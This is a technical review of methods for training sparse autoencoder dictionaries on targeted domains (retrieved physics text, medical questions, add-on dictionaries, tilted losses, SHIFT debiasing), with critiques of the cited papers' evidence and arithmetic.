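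On the papers, the two selections reranked with TracIn did best and were about equal. Contriever alone did slightly worse, followed by BM25 alone and then the broad-text control. Contriever also beat BM25 on the instructions, where BM25's performance fell sharply, probably because BM25 picks out documents with the vocabulary of research papers, much of which has to do with how papers are written.

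Muhamed and colleagues also trained a dictionary repeatedly on the seed set. This improved the results on papers but worsened them on instructions, so testing on papers alone would not have revealed the problem. If the run lasted 1,000 steps like the others, it went through the 9,200 tokens about 445 times. The dictionary had probably fitted the form of the seed text, much like the hypothetical dictionary in the previous section that used its only latent for formatting.

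The experiment on toxic text gave a similar ranking. It used 4,072 seed tokens to retrieve 5.25 million tokens, then fine-tuned the dictionary on them for 500 steps. Contriever with TracIn reranking did best, followed by Contriever alone, BM25 with TracIn, BM25 alone and the control. Adding TracIn to Contriever helped only marginally in both domains, so Contriever alone is probably enough for most purposes.

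These results are good evidence that retrieved text improves reconstruction in the target domain, because the control rules out extra training as the explanation. Both test sets are about physics, so the results don't show how fine-tuning affects reconstruction of other text. Some loss there is likely, because fine-tuning overwrites the general dictionary's weights, whereas an add-on dictionary leaves them unchanged.

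### Coverage of rare tokens

Lower perplexity doesn't show that the dictionary gained latents for rare concepts. To look for such latents, Muhamed and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into next-token scores. This gives the tokens that the latent would promote if no later layer changed anything. They recorded the top ten tokens for every latent, sorted the tokens in the physics papers by frequency, and counted how many in each frequency band appeared in at least one latent's top ten.

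At an L0 of about 100, the dictionary fine-tuned on text retrieved with Contriever covered a clearly larger share of the rare tokens than the control. Many of the rare tokens it covered were physics terms. This is consistent with the argument that training on narrow text leaves more capacity for rare features.

A token is only a rough proxy for a concept, because a latent can promote a token without being active when the corresponding idea comes up, and many ideas have no token of their own. Later layers can also change what a direction does, and Muhamed and colleagues state in the published version that the measure assumes the logit lens reads the latents correctly. The test involves no intervention, so it can't show that the model uses the new latents.

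The paper includes descriptions, written by a language model, of a few latents in each dictionary. In the general dictionary, latent 0 was active on the token "0" in scientific notation and citations, and its description barely changed after fine-tuning. Latent 7 changed from punctuation in technical lists to the word "by" before a variable or label. Latent 4, which had no description before, now responded to academic writing about science. None of the printed descriptions is about a specific physics concept, such as entropy or spin. This is a tiny sample of the 16,384 latents, but it suggests that part of the improvement came from learning how scientific text is written.

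### Giving more weight to the worst errors

Physics has rare concepts of its own, and a loss that averages over tokens still favours the common ones. Muhamed and colleagues therefore also tried a different average. It comes from *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020), an earlier paper that Smith co-wrote. For a batch of $N$ data points with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, the tilted loss is

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right).$$

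The number $t$ is the tilt. As *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) explains, the formula approaches the ordinary average as $t$ approaches zero and the largest loss as $t$ goes to infinity. Differentiating it shows how this affects training. The gradient is a weighted average of the individual gradients, with weights

$$\frac{e^{\,t L_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,t L_j}}.$$

Suppose the dictionary's losses on a batch of four tokens are 1, 1, 1 and 3. The fourth token contains a rare concept that the dictionary reconstructs badly.

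| Tilt | Tilted loss | Weight on the fourth token | Weight on each other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 1.50 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 1.95 | 71% | 10% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 95% | 2% |
| 500 | 3.00 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

A second dictionary with a loss of 1.8 on every token would have a worse ordinary average than the first, at 1.8 against 1.5. But because all its losses are equal, its tilted loss would be 1.8 at every tilt, which already beats the first dictionary at a tilt of 1. Training with a tilted loss trades somewhat worse reconstruction of common material for fewer severe failures.

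Muhamed and colleagues used tilts of 500 and one billion. At a tilt of 500, a token with a loss of 3.00 has about 148 times the weight of one with a loss of 2.99, so one or a few tokens can determine a training step. Because the formula weights tokens by loss rather than rarity, the most heavily weighted token might represent a rare concept, but it could also come from a corrupted string or have an unusually long activation vector.

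They first studied the effect on a model with one million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They trained two dictionaries from scratch, one with the ordinary loss and one with a tilt of one billion. Each had 64 latents, of which 16 were active on an average token. The tilted dictionary had a lower maximum error and a slightly higher average error, and it reconstructed rare tokens better. Its decoder directions were also more spread out. It took 40 principal components to explain their variance, compared with 21 for the ordinary dictionary. The loss worked as designed, but these dictionaries are a weak guide to larger ones because they are hardly sparse, with a quarter of their latents active at once.

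For physics, Muhamed and colleagues added the tilt while fine-tuning the Gemma-2b dictionary on text retrieved with Contriever. A larger share of the tilted dictionaries' coverage, as measured with the logit lens, fell on rare tokens, and this share grew with the tilt. However, the comparison scales each dictionary's total coverage to 1, so a dictionary could also raise this share by covering fewer common tokens. On toxic text, the two tilts gave overlapping curves.

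The tilt also narrowed the range of useful L0 values. Perplexity was competitive with that of ordinary fine-tuning at an L0 of 85 to 100 on physics text and 100 to 140 on toxic text. Reconstruction was worse outside the physics range. Muhamed and colleagues suggest widening the range by adjusting the sparsity penalty during training.

On physics papers, latents tended to be active more often after ordinary fine-tuning than in the broad-text control, whereas after tilted fine-tuning many were active less often and a few became broader. Muhamed and colleagues interpret the less active latents as specialized for rare concepts. But a latent that had become less useful for physics would also be active less often, so the counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

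### Which dictionaries were easier to interpret

Muhamed and colleagues scored interpretability with a simpler form of the automated test described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from the ten passages that activated it most strongly, then predicted whether each of ten other passages activated it; five did. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Answering "active" for every passage would score 0.67.

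The dictionary fine-tuned with the ordinary loss reconstructed physics text better than the broad-text control but was no more interpretable. The tilted dictionaries scored higher on interpretability than both. Better reconstruction of a domain therefore doesn't guarantee latents that are easier to describe, which is a problem for anyone who uses perplexity to judge whether a targeted dictionary has worked.

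The tilted dictionaries' higher scores are harder to interpret. Muhamed and colleagues attribute them to coarser latents, which combine to describe rarer things. Coarse latents are easier to describe, but someone looking for a single rare concept wants a latent specific to it. They accept a trade-off, in which tilting helps detect rare concepts and the ordinary loss gives finer control.

The paper also argues theoretically that tilting makes latents more interpretable. The argument uses the minimum description length principle, under which the best representation is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. It assumes one large and one small cluster of data points, with each latent either on or off. Tilting is supposed to make latents slightly more active on the large cluster and much less active on the small one. The total description gets shorter if this saves more bits on the small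 cluster than it adds on the large one.

The paper illustrates this with 900 points in the large cluster, where the chance that a latent is active rises from 0.10 to 0.12, and 100 in the small one, where it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The cost per latent is the binary entropy $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Muhamed and colleagues give $H(0.10) - H(0.12)$ as $-0.031$ bits and find a total saving of 25.2 bits per latent. The correct difference is about $-0.06037$ bits, which gives

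$$900 \times (-0.06037) + 100 \times 0.531 \approx -1.2.$$

With the arithmetic corrected, tilting makes the description slightly longer in the paper's own example. Other numbers would satisfy the condition, but the paper assumes the necessary changes in activity rather than deriving them from the tilted loss. The case that tilting improves interpretability therefore rests on the F1 scores.

### Removing gender from a classifier

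Muhamed and colleagues also tested their dictionaries by intervention. They used SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) proposed for removing an unwanted signal from a classifier.

The task is to tell professors from nurses using data from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. In the training set every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so a classifier can get every training example right by detecting gender. The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the classifier's accuracies on these four groups.

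SHIFT has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biased data, and estimate which latents contribute most to its answers.
2. Inspect those latents and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant latents while the model processes each biography.
4. If desired, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those latents still off.

The procedure is meant for cases where no unbiased labels are available. In the original experiment, Marks and colleagues found 67 influential latents in Pythia-70M, judged 55 of them irrelevant from the text that activated them, and switched those 55 off.

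For the specialised version, Muhamed and colleagues started with general dictionaries for every layer of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 latents, trained on 2 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. They used Contriever to retrieve 8 million tokens based on five biographies, then fine-tuned all the dictionaries on those tokens for one pass with the ordinary loss. In a harsher test, they also fine-tuned only the first 4,096 latents of each general dictionary, discarding the rest. The table gives accuracies in percent. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

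| Dictionary | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | |
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut to an eighth | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

A classifier trained directly on balanced data reached 91.9 on its worst group. Before retraining, the specialised dictionaries outperformed the general ones by 12.5 percentage points, closing most of the gap to that figure, but after retraining the difference was half a point.

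The rest of the table suggests why. Switching off latents removes some information about profession along with gender, and it shifts the activations away from those the classifier was trained on. The old classifier can then perform badly on one group even if it no longer relies much on gender. Retraining adapts it to the altered activations, but this only works if little gender information is left, because gender predicts every training label perfectly and the classifier will otherwise learn it again.

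With the full-size dictionaries, gender accuracy was near 50 both before and after retraining, so the general and specialised sets had each removed most of the usable gender information. The specialised set's advantage probably came from doing less damage to other information, and retraining could repair that damage. With the cut-down dictionaries, the general version left gender accuracy at 68.2, retraining did not lower it, and the specialised version kept an advantage of more than 30 points. Retraining needs no new labels, so a practitioner would normally do it, and would then gain almost nothing from specialisation unless the general dictionary was poor.

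However, the test with cut-down dictionaries is biased towards fine-tuning. An arbitrary eighth of a dictionary's latents isn't equivalent to a dictionary trained at that size, because those latents were trained to work with the others. Any further training would probably have repaired some of the damage, but Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned one version on retrieved text and gave the other no further training. Unlike the physics experiment, this one had no control fine-tuned on broad text, so we can't tell how much of the gain was due to the retrieved text.

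Muhamed and colleagues also chose which latents to switch off using the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. They ranked latents by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set rather than inspecting them, tried switching off between 1 and 200, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. The result measures how well gender can be separated with the right labels, and an analyst without those labels may not do as well.

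The latents for the two dictionaries may have been selected by different methods. The general dictionary's figures exactly match those of Marks and colleagues, both before and after retraining. In that earlier paper, worst-group accuracy was 76.0 for the 55 latents that people had judged irrelevant, but only 62.9 for 55 latents chosen using balanced labels. If Muhamed and colleagues carried over the earlier figures, the 12.5-point gain reflects a change in selection method as well as dictionary. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because they also tuned the number of latents.

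Automatic selection is defensible in itself. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) chose latents with a classifier for the unwanted signal, then had a language model keep only those it could interpret as irrelevant to the task. Scores with and without this second step correlated at 0.81, so including it should matter less for ranking dictionaries than for judging whether a person could find the right latents unaided.

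*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for dictionaries, includes an automated form of SHIFT that also covers Amazon product reviews. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that switching off latents achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is accuracy before the intervention and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. Using the profession accuracies above, and 93.0 from the classifier trained on balanced data as $A_{\text{oracle}}$, the formula gives 0.86 for the general dictionaries and 0.91 for the specialised ones. The difference looks much smaller than in worst-group accuracy because low accuracy in one group has less effect on an average over all four.

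### Whether Bias in Bios tests rare concepts

A more basic objection is that gender is not a rare concept in biographies. Pronouns such as "she" and "his" are among the most common words in English, so a general dictionary should already have latents for them. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, tested how much the task depends on such words. Of the 55 latents in the original experiment, 10 came from the dictionary placed directly after the embedding, where the model has only looked up each token. Switching off those 10 alone gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3, close to the 76.0 for all 55, while switching off only the other 45 gave 58.5.

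The post also reports a test without dictionaries, in which pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biased training text and a classifier was trained on an early layer. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.2, about the same as with the specialised dictionaries, though the comparison is only approximate because the classifiers were trained on different layers. Deletion worked less well on the layer used in the original experiment, where overall accuracy was 86.5. The post concludes that the dataset is too easy, but does not treat this as evidence against SHIFT itself.

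Other evidence suggests that tests of this kind depend on common features. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B reached on average 85% of their final SHIFT score within the first tenth of training, about 20 million tokens. Features learned that early are unlikely to be rare. Muhamed and colleagues' diagram of the specialised dictionaries' influential latents shows many that respond to gendered pronouns and names. The specialised dictionaries have more of these latents than the general ones, which may help to remove gender cleanly, but they don't represent the missing rare concepts that motivated the method.

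The two main successes also came from different dictionaries. The dictionaries in the Bias in Bios test were trained with the ordinary loss, which had not improved interpretability on physics text. The tilted dictionaries were easier to interpret but were not tested in a comparable intervention.

### Other evidence on choosing the text

No independent group seems to have repeated the retrieval experiments. The closest related result is in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), in a short note on bioweapons features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's dictionary with 34 million latents had few such features, and the most relevant ones concerned materials for dangerous or illegal products such as bombs and recreational drugs. The team then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the training mix. With this data added, the latent most useful for recognising harmful biology prompts was active on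 passages about modifying pathogens, and another important latent concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

This supports the idea that changing the training text can produce more specific latents, in a much larger model and for a concept that really was missing. It also shows that a trainer can add domain text to a general mix instead of fine-tuning on domain text alone. But Anthropic asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results from a lab meeting. The added text was synthetic, so the new latents may partly reflect how such text is written. The note reports no test on naturally written documents or on the quality of the other latents.

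Another option is to select text for variety rather than for similarity to a seed set. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a strategy, common in other areas of machine learning, that repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already selected. This might pick up rare material that a search for similar text misses, though it would also tend to pick outliers.

The same paper cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that dictionaries trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. Dictionaries fine-tuned from the same general dictionary should differ less, because their latents start out the same. Latents that first appear during fine-tuning are learned only from the retrieved text. Muhamed and colleagues averaged perplexity over three training runs but did not report whether the same new latents appeared in each.

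## Training on one domain and adding a second dictionary

Fine-tuning a general dictionary alters its weights, so latents that described other kinds of text may change or disappear. Instead of fine-tuning, researchers have tried training a new dictionary on the domain alone, training a small add-on dictionary to correct a general one, and oversampling the domain by adding extra text about it to the broad corpus.

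Each design keeps different things fixed. A domain-only dictionary can have the same size and loss as a general one, so that only the training text differs. An add-on leaves the general latents unchanged but adds new ones and raises L0. Oversampling can keep the dictionary's size and its broad training text, but every latent trains on the new mix.

### A dictionary trained only on medical questions

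In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that researchers should confine each dictionary to one domain instead of building ever larger general dictionaries. They tested this on medicine, using about 195,000 examples from six public datasets. All but 450 of the examples were multiple-choice, and about 183,000 came from a collection of medical entrance exam questions. They put every example into the same format so that the dictionary would need fewer latents for the structure of the text.

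They trained JumpReLU dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Each dictionary was trained on 49 million tokens, and the Gemma Scope dictionaries on 80 to 330 times as many. For the 2B model, the dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents and a target L0 of 20. For the 9B model, they used seven widths, doubling from 16,384 to about a million, and raised the target L0 with width from 20 to about 650. The effects of having more latents and of having more of them active therefore can't be separated in the 9B runs.

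O'Neill and colleagues report that their medical dictionaries explained 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope at every L0, but they don't specify whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The dictionaries also recovered more of the model's loss, measured against a baseline of zeroing the activation.

O'Neill and colleagues don't say which text they used to measure these results. Their interpretability tests used the medical dataset, so the variance figures probably come from medical questions too. They also mention no held-out test set, and training on 49 million of roughly 50 million tokens would have left little text for one. Any overlap between the training and test text may not matter much, because each token appeared only about once in training. The shared format is a bigger concern, since Gemma Scope had to reconstruct thousands of identically laid out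 exam questions with latents learned from ordinary text. Muhamed and colleagues checked for this problem in their physics experiment by using a second test set in another format. O'Neill and colleagues report no such test, for example on clinical notes, and no results outside medicine.

They also didn't fine-tune a general dictionary on the same tokens, or use their own code to train one on 49 million tokens of broad text. Their comparison shows that a medical dictionary reconstructs medical text better than a ready-made general one, but not that training from scratch is better than adapting the general one.

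### Medical latents and their scores

The latents themselves are the more appealing part of the paper. These are some of the examples that O'Neill and colleagues print, with F1 scores from an automated interpretability test like the one Muhamed and colleagues used:

| Medical dictionary | F1 | Gemma Scope on medical text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious mononucleosis | 1.00 | Forms of "get" | 0.99 |
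| Femur injuries | 1.00 | The word "often" | 0.98 |
| Taste sensations | 0.94 | The articles "a" and "an" | 0.94 |
| Catalase test for bacteria | 0.91 | Images in medical contexts | 0.91 |

The medical latents are clearly more useful to a doctor, but the ten printed ones have the same average F1 as the nine from Gemma Scope, 0.95. A latent for "often" is as easy to describe as one for mononucleosis. The medical list also includes some general latents, such as one for negation and one for words like "except" and "although".

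O'Neill and colleagues report higher scores for the medical dictionary across a larger sample, but it had 65,000 latents, while the Gemma Scope dictionary they compared it to had 32,000. They scored at most 1,000 latents per dictionary and left out any with fewer than 250 examples in the medical text. This filter removes the rarest latents, which training on narrow text is supposed to supply.

The paper also matches each Gemma Scope latent with its closest counterpart in a medical dictionary. Pairs with similar decoder directions usually had similar encoder directions too, so some latents appear in both dictionaries. The paper doesn't report how many medical latents have no counterpart, so it's unclear how much of the medical dictionary is new.

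### What the medical dictionary leaves unexplained

Like Engels and colleagues, O'Neill and colleagues separated the part of the error that a linear function of the activation can predict from the rest. They added the linear prediction of the error to the reconstruction and measured the share of the activation's variance that was still unexplained, which they call the nonlinear fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If the dictionary alone leaves a share $E$ unexplained, and the linear function predicts a share $R^2$ of that error, then approximately

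$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx E\,(1-R^2).$$

The medical dictionaries had a lower $R^2$ than Gemma Scope and a higher nonlinear fraction. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that medical training captured most of the linear structure and left a smaller, more purely nonlinear error. The total error could be smaller, but its nonlinear part could not, because they define the nonlinear fraction as a share of the activation's variance, not of the error. A higher value therefore means that more of the activation was left unexplained.

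The total error can fall while its nonlinear part grows. As an invented example, suppose Gemma Scope leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the linear function predicts half of this error. The linear and nonlinear parts are then 15% of the variance each. If a medical dictionary leaves 20% unexplained and the function predicts a tenth of this error, the linear part is 2% and the nonlinear part is 18%. The total error is ten percentage points lower than with Gemma Scope, and the nonlinear part is three points higher.

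The result therefore supports the claim that training on medical data picks up linear structure that Gemma Scope misses, but it undermines the paper's stronger claim that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires. O'Neill and colleagues base the stronger claim on their dictionaries leaving "minimal" linear and nonlinear variance, but the nonlinear part increased. Short training could be one cause of the increase, because poorly set activation thresholds would add errors that no linear function can predict.

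In their discussion, O'Neill and colleagues write that steering experiments confirmed more precise control over the model's behaviour. The paper contains no method, table or figure for these experiments, and its plans for future work include testing whether the latents are useful in practice. The evidence for the medical dictionaries is limited to reconstruction and automated descriptions.

One later result suggests that a general dictionary may already be adequate for medical text. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested ready-made dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2 on MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google. The dictionaries explained 99.72% of the variance on 100 medical prompts and 99.74% on 100 general ones. Language-model dictionaries usually explain much less. A few directions with very large values may account for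 nearly all of the variance here, and if so, a missing medical feature would hardly change the score. The paper also describes Gemma Scope 2 as built for Gemma 2, but Google made it for Gemma 3, so the paper's account of the test may be unreliable.

### Training on a general dictionary's error

In SAE Boost, the method from *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, the add-on estimates the general dictionary's error by computing

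$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}.$$

The encoder takes the whole activation $x$ as input, but the decoder only has to reconstruct what the general dictionary missed. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is the sparsity penalty. To use both dictionaries in the model, researchers replace the activation with $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second dictionary has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing on tokens where none of its latents is active.

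An add-on should find rarer features than a domain-only dictionary of the same size. In the earlier invented example with a formatting feature, a domain-only dictionary trained with the usual loss used its only latent for formatting. If a general dictionary already had latents for formatting and for features A and B, nearly all the remaining error would come from feature C, so an add-on would use its only latent for C.

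A 2024 experiment compared an add-on dictionary, a domain-only dictionary and a fine-tuned general dictionary on the layer-12 residual stream of Gemma 2B. The data came from textbooks in subjects such as biology, physics and maths, with between 1 and 10 million tokens per subject. The general dictionary had 16 latents for each entry in the activation vector, and the add-on and the domain-only dictionary each had two.

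The measure of fidelity was the share of the general dictionary's cross-entropy gap that each method closed:

$$\frac{L_{\text{general}} - L_{\text{new}}}{L_{\text{general}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model on the textbooks, and the other two are its losses with the general and the new dictionary spliced in. If these were 2.0, 2.4 and 2.1, the new dictionary would have closed 75% of the gap. This is a stricter test than the usual loss-recovered metric, because the baseline is a working dictionary instead of activations set to zero.

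Fine-tuning and domain-only training closed slightly more of the gap than the add-on did at the same L0. The add-on's L0 counts the active latents of both dictionaries. The domain-only dictionary did this with an eighth as many latents as the general one, which is good evidence that narrow text needs fewer latents.

However, the add-on's latents were active much less often on ordinary web text than those of the other two. Fine-tuning had hardly changed the general dictionary's encoder, so each latent was active on nearly the same passages as before and would have received the same description. The fine-tuned dictionary apparently reconstructed activations on physics text better by adjusting many general latents slightly, without gaining latents for physics concepts.

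Two people then rated 100 random latents from the add-on and 100 from the domain-only dictionary for college maths, without knowing which dictionary each came from. A latent scored 0 if it had nothing to do with maths, 1 for a loose association and 2 for a strong one, such as a latent for base cases in proofs by induction. The add-on's latents scored higher on average, and a second round on biology gave similar results. Across the two subjects, the raters marked 22 of the add-on's 200 latents as especially good, compared with 7 of the domain-only dictionary's 200. Although the ratings were blind, they are subjective and cover only one model.

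The experiment called the add-on a "Specialized SAE", or SSAE. Muhamed and colleagues use the same name for a general dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text. Results for "SSAEs" may therefore refer to the add-on, which leaves the general latents unchanged, or to fine-tuning, which changes them all.

### How add-ons affect other text

The SAE Boost experiments used far more text and tested the effect on other domains. The team trained a general dictionary for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B on educational web pages and used a public one for Llama-3.1-8B. They then trained each add-on dictionary on a billion tokens of chemistry, Russian text or UN debates. Each add-on had 1,024 latents, with about five active on an average token.

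For comparison, they added 1,024 latents to the general dictionary itself and trained only those, and also fine-tuned the whole dictionary. The table gives the share of variance explained for Qwen, first on the target domain and then on general text.

| Method | Chemistry | Russian | UN debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on (SAE Boost) | 0.716 / 0.719 | 0.725 / 0.719 | 0.774 / 0.719 |
| New latents in the general dictionary | 0.726 / 0.714 | 0.741 / 0.708 | 0.774 / 0.716 |
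| Full fine-tuning | 0.837 / 0.448 | 0.829 / 0.517 | 0.850 / 0.515 |

On its own, the general dictionary explained 0.571 of the variance on chemistry, 0.455 on Russian, 0.693 on UN debates and 0.719 on general text. The add-ons improved every domain with almost no loss elsewhere. Results for Llama were similar, although the gain on Russian was much smaller, from 0.657 to 0.713. Llama's general dictionary already explained far more of the variance on Russian, so the benefit of an add-on depends heavily on how poorly the general dictionary covers the domain.

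Full fine-tuning reconstructed the target domains best and general text by far the worst. In the textbook experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning barely changed the latents, probably because it used much less text. The textbooks had at most 10 million tokens per subject, a hundredth of the amount used in SAE Boost. A short fine-tune may leave a general dictionary nearly intact and add few new latents, while a long one may turn it into a domain dictionary.

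The fine-tuned dictionaries also needed fewer active latents. On UN debates, full fine-tuning explained 0.850 of the variance at an L0 of 50, while the add-on explained 0.774 at 61. Allowing the add-on ten times as many active latents raised the total L0 to 106 but the variance explained to only 0.798. An add-on can't adjust the general latents to suit the domain, and more active latents didn't make up for this.

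Training on the error may not be what makes SAE Boost work. Adding new latents to a frozen dictionary minimises the same squared error if the old latents keep the same strengths, because the extended dictionary's error, $x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e})$, equals $e - \hat{e}$. The methods probably differ because old and new latents in one dictionary compete to be among the most active, whereas an add-on has its own limit on active latents. This fits the results in the table, where the two methods explained about the same variance in each domain, but adding the new latents to the general dictionary made L0 3 to 9 higher and results on general text slightly worse.

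Add-ons can also work together. With all three active, variance explained fell by about 0.01 or less in each target domain and stayed above 0.71 on general text. Someone could therefore add several domain dictionaries to a general dictionary without retraining the general one.

The paper also reports that cross-entropy fell with the add-on, from 0.935 to 0.767 on chemistry for Qwen, and from 4.716 to 2.060 on Russian. The paper defines these figures as changes in loss, but they look like total losses. It doesn't give the unmodified model's loss on the same text, so it isn't clear how much of the gap to that model the add-ons closed.

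An add-on trained on too few tokens can worsen the reconstruction of general text. In the SAE Boost experiments, add-ons trained on fewer than 100 million tokens reduced the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and the harm became negligible after about 200 million. One figure's caption instead puts the threshold for harm at 50 million. The textbook corpora were far smaller than 50 million tokens. Users can leave an add-on out when they study other text, but this doesn't work well for a document that mixes chemistry with something else.

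To check whether the new latents represented something new, the team compared five chemistry latents with the most similar directions in the general dictionary. The closest matches to a latent for oxygen in chemical contexts were latents for numerical thresholds, people's names and risk. A latent for energy values in chemistry had closer matches, including a latent for chemical reactions. So some decoder directions were new, but a combination of several general latents might still have represented the same concept.

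Descriptions of the add-on's latents also scored higher on detection, averaging 0.75 compared with 0.67 for a sample of general latents. But the team scored the add-on on chemistry text and the general dictionary on web pages. The difference may arise only because it is easier to predict when a latent will be active on chemistry text. Scoring the general latents on chemistry as well would have settled the question. The team did not test whether changing any of these latents changes what the model writes.

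### Oversampling one topic in a broad mix

Oversampling keeps general text in the training data, so the resulting dictionary should merge fewer features than an add-on dictionary trained only on domain text. The main example of oversampling is the bioweapons experiment from the previous section, in which Anthropic added synthetic text to a broad training mix.

Anthropic oversampled text on a chosen topic because finding every feature in even one layer might take more compute than pretraining the model. The team hoped the extra text would lead the dictionary to learn that topic's features first. Its note doesn't give the proportion of biology text in the mix, the number of new latents or the effect on reconstruction, so readers can't work out from it how much text to add or how many general latents the dictionary would lose.

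The SAE Boost paper comes closest to directly testing an add-on against a single dictionary trained on mixed data. It compares the add-on with versions of the general dictionary fine-tuned on several data mixtures for different numbers of steps, measuring variance explained on both UN debates and general web text. The add-on gave the better compromise between the two kinds of text. But the fine-tuning started from a finished dictionary, and one trained on the mixture from the beginning might arrange its latents differently.

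### Fidelity, rarity and cost

The method that reconstructs a domain best is not necessarily the best one for finding rare concepts. Most of the error on chemistry text comes from features that occur throughout it, and fine-tuning or domain-only training can fit all of these more closely. An add-on dictionary has less influence on these common features, which limits its reconstruction score but leaves more of its latents for rare ones. An add-on is therefore probably the better choice for finding a missing concept, despite its lower score.

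Concept frequency also explains how so little medical text could be enough. The concept in the earlier example appears once in a billion tokens of web text and once in ten thousand tokens of a specialised corpus. It would therefore appear about 16 times in the 16 billion tokens used to train a general dictionary, but about 4,900 times in the 49 million used to train a domain dictionary. Training the domain dictionary would also take a small fraction of the compute.

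*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) measured how much distinct text a dictionary needs by keeping the total amount of training fixed and varying how often the same activations were repeated. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that it is active on none of $U$ distinct tokens is $(1-p)^U$. Repeating the data lets a dictionary fit the features in it more closely, but the dictionary still can't learn a feature that never appears there.

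Dictionaries with about 32,000 latents on Llama-3.1 8B were trained on 640 million tokens in total, counting repeats. With 40 million distinct tokens of Python code, or 80 million of mathematical text, variance explained was within 0.005 of its value with no repetition. On broad web text, the number of distinct tokens needed roughly doubled each time the dictionary doubled in size, from at least 20 million for 16,000 latents to at least 160 million for 128,000.

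By this standard, 49 million medical tokens might be enough for the smaller dictionaries of O'Neill and colleagues, but are probably far too few for the one with a million latents. If the trend on web text holds at that size, that dictionary would need over a billion distinct tokens, although exam questions vary less than web pages, so fewer may be enough. O'Neill and colleagues also trained on their text only once. Repeating it might have improved reconstruction, so the reported advantage over Gemma Scope could be an underestimate in this respect.

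Narrow text can be harder to reconstruct than web text. With no repetition of training data, Koriagin and colleagues' maths dictionary explained 0.667 of the variance on maths text, and their Python dictionary explained 0.716 on code. A web-text dictionary of the same size and L0 explained 0.680 on web text. Koriagin and colleagues didn't test the web dictionary on maths or code, so their results help in deciding how much domain text to collect but don't show how much better a domain dictionary would be.

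Good reconstruction can also be misleading when a dictionary is trained on few tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared budgets from 5 million to 500 million tokens across three language models. Reconstruction often came close to its 500-million-token level with much less text, but the features became more reproducible as the budget grew. A medical dictionary trained on 49 million tokens could therefore reconstruct exam questions well and still have latents that another training run wouldn't find.

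The size of the new dictionary has less effect on the total compute, because most of the compute goes into running the language model to collect activations. An add-on with 1,024 latents that needs a billion tokens therefore takes almost as much compute as a larger dictionary trained on the same text. The add-on saves compute by reusing a general dictionary that someone else has already trained. Oversampling doesn't save this compute if the trainer starts again with the whole broad corpus, so it makes most sense for an organisation that was going to train a new general dictionary anyway.

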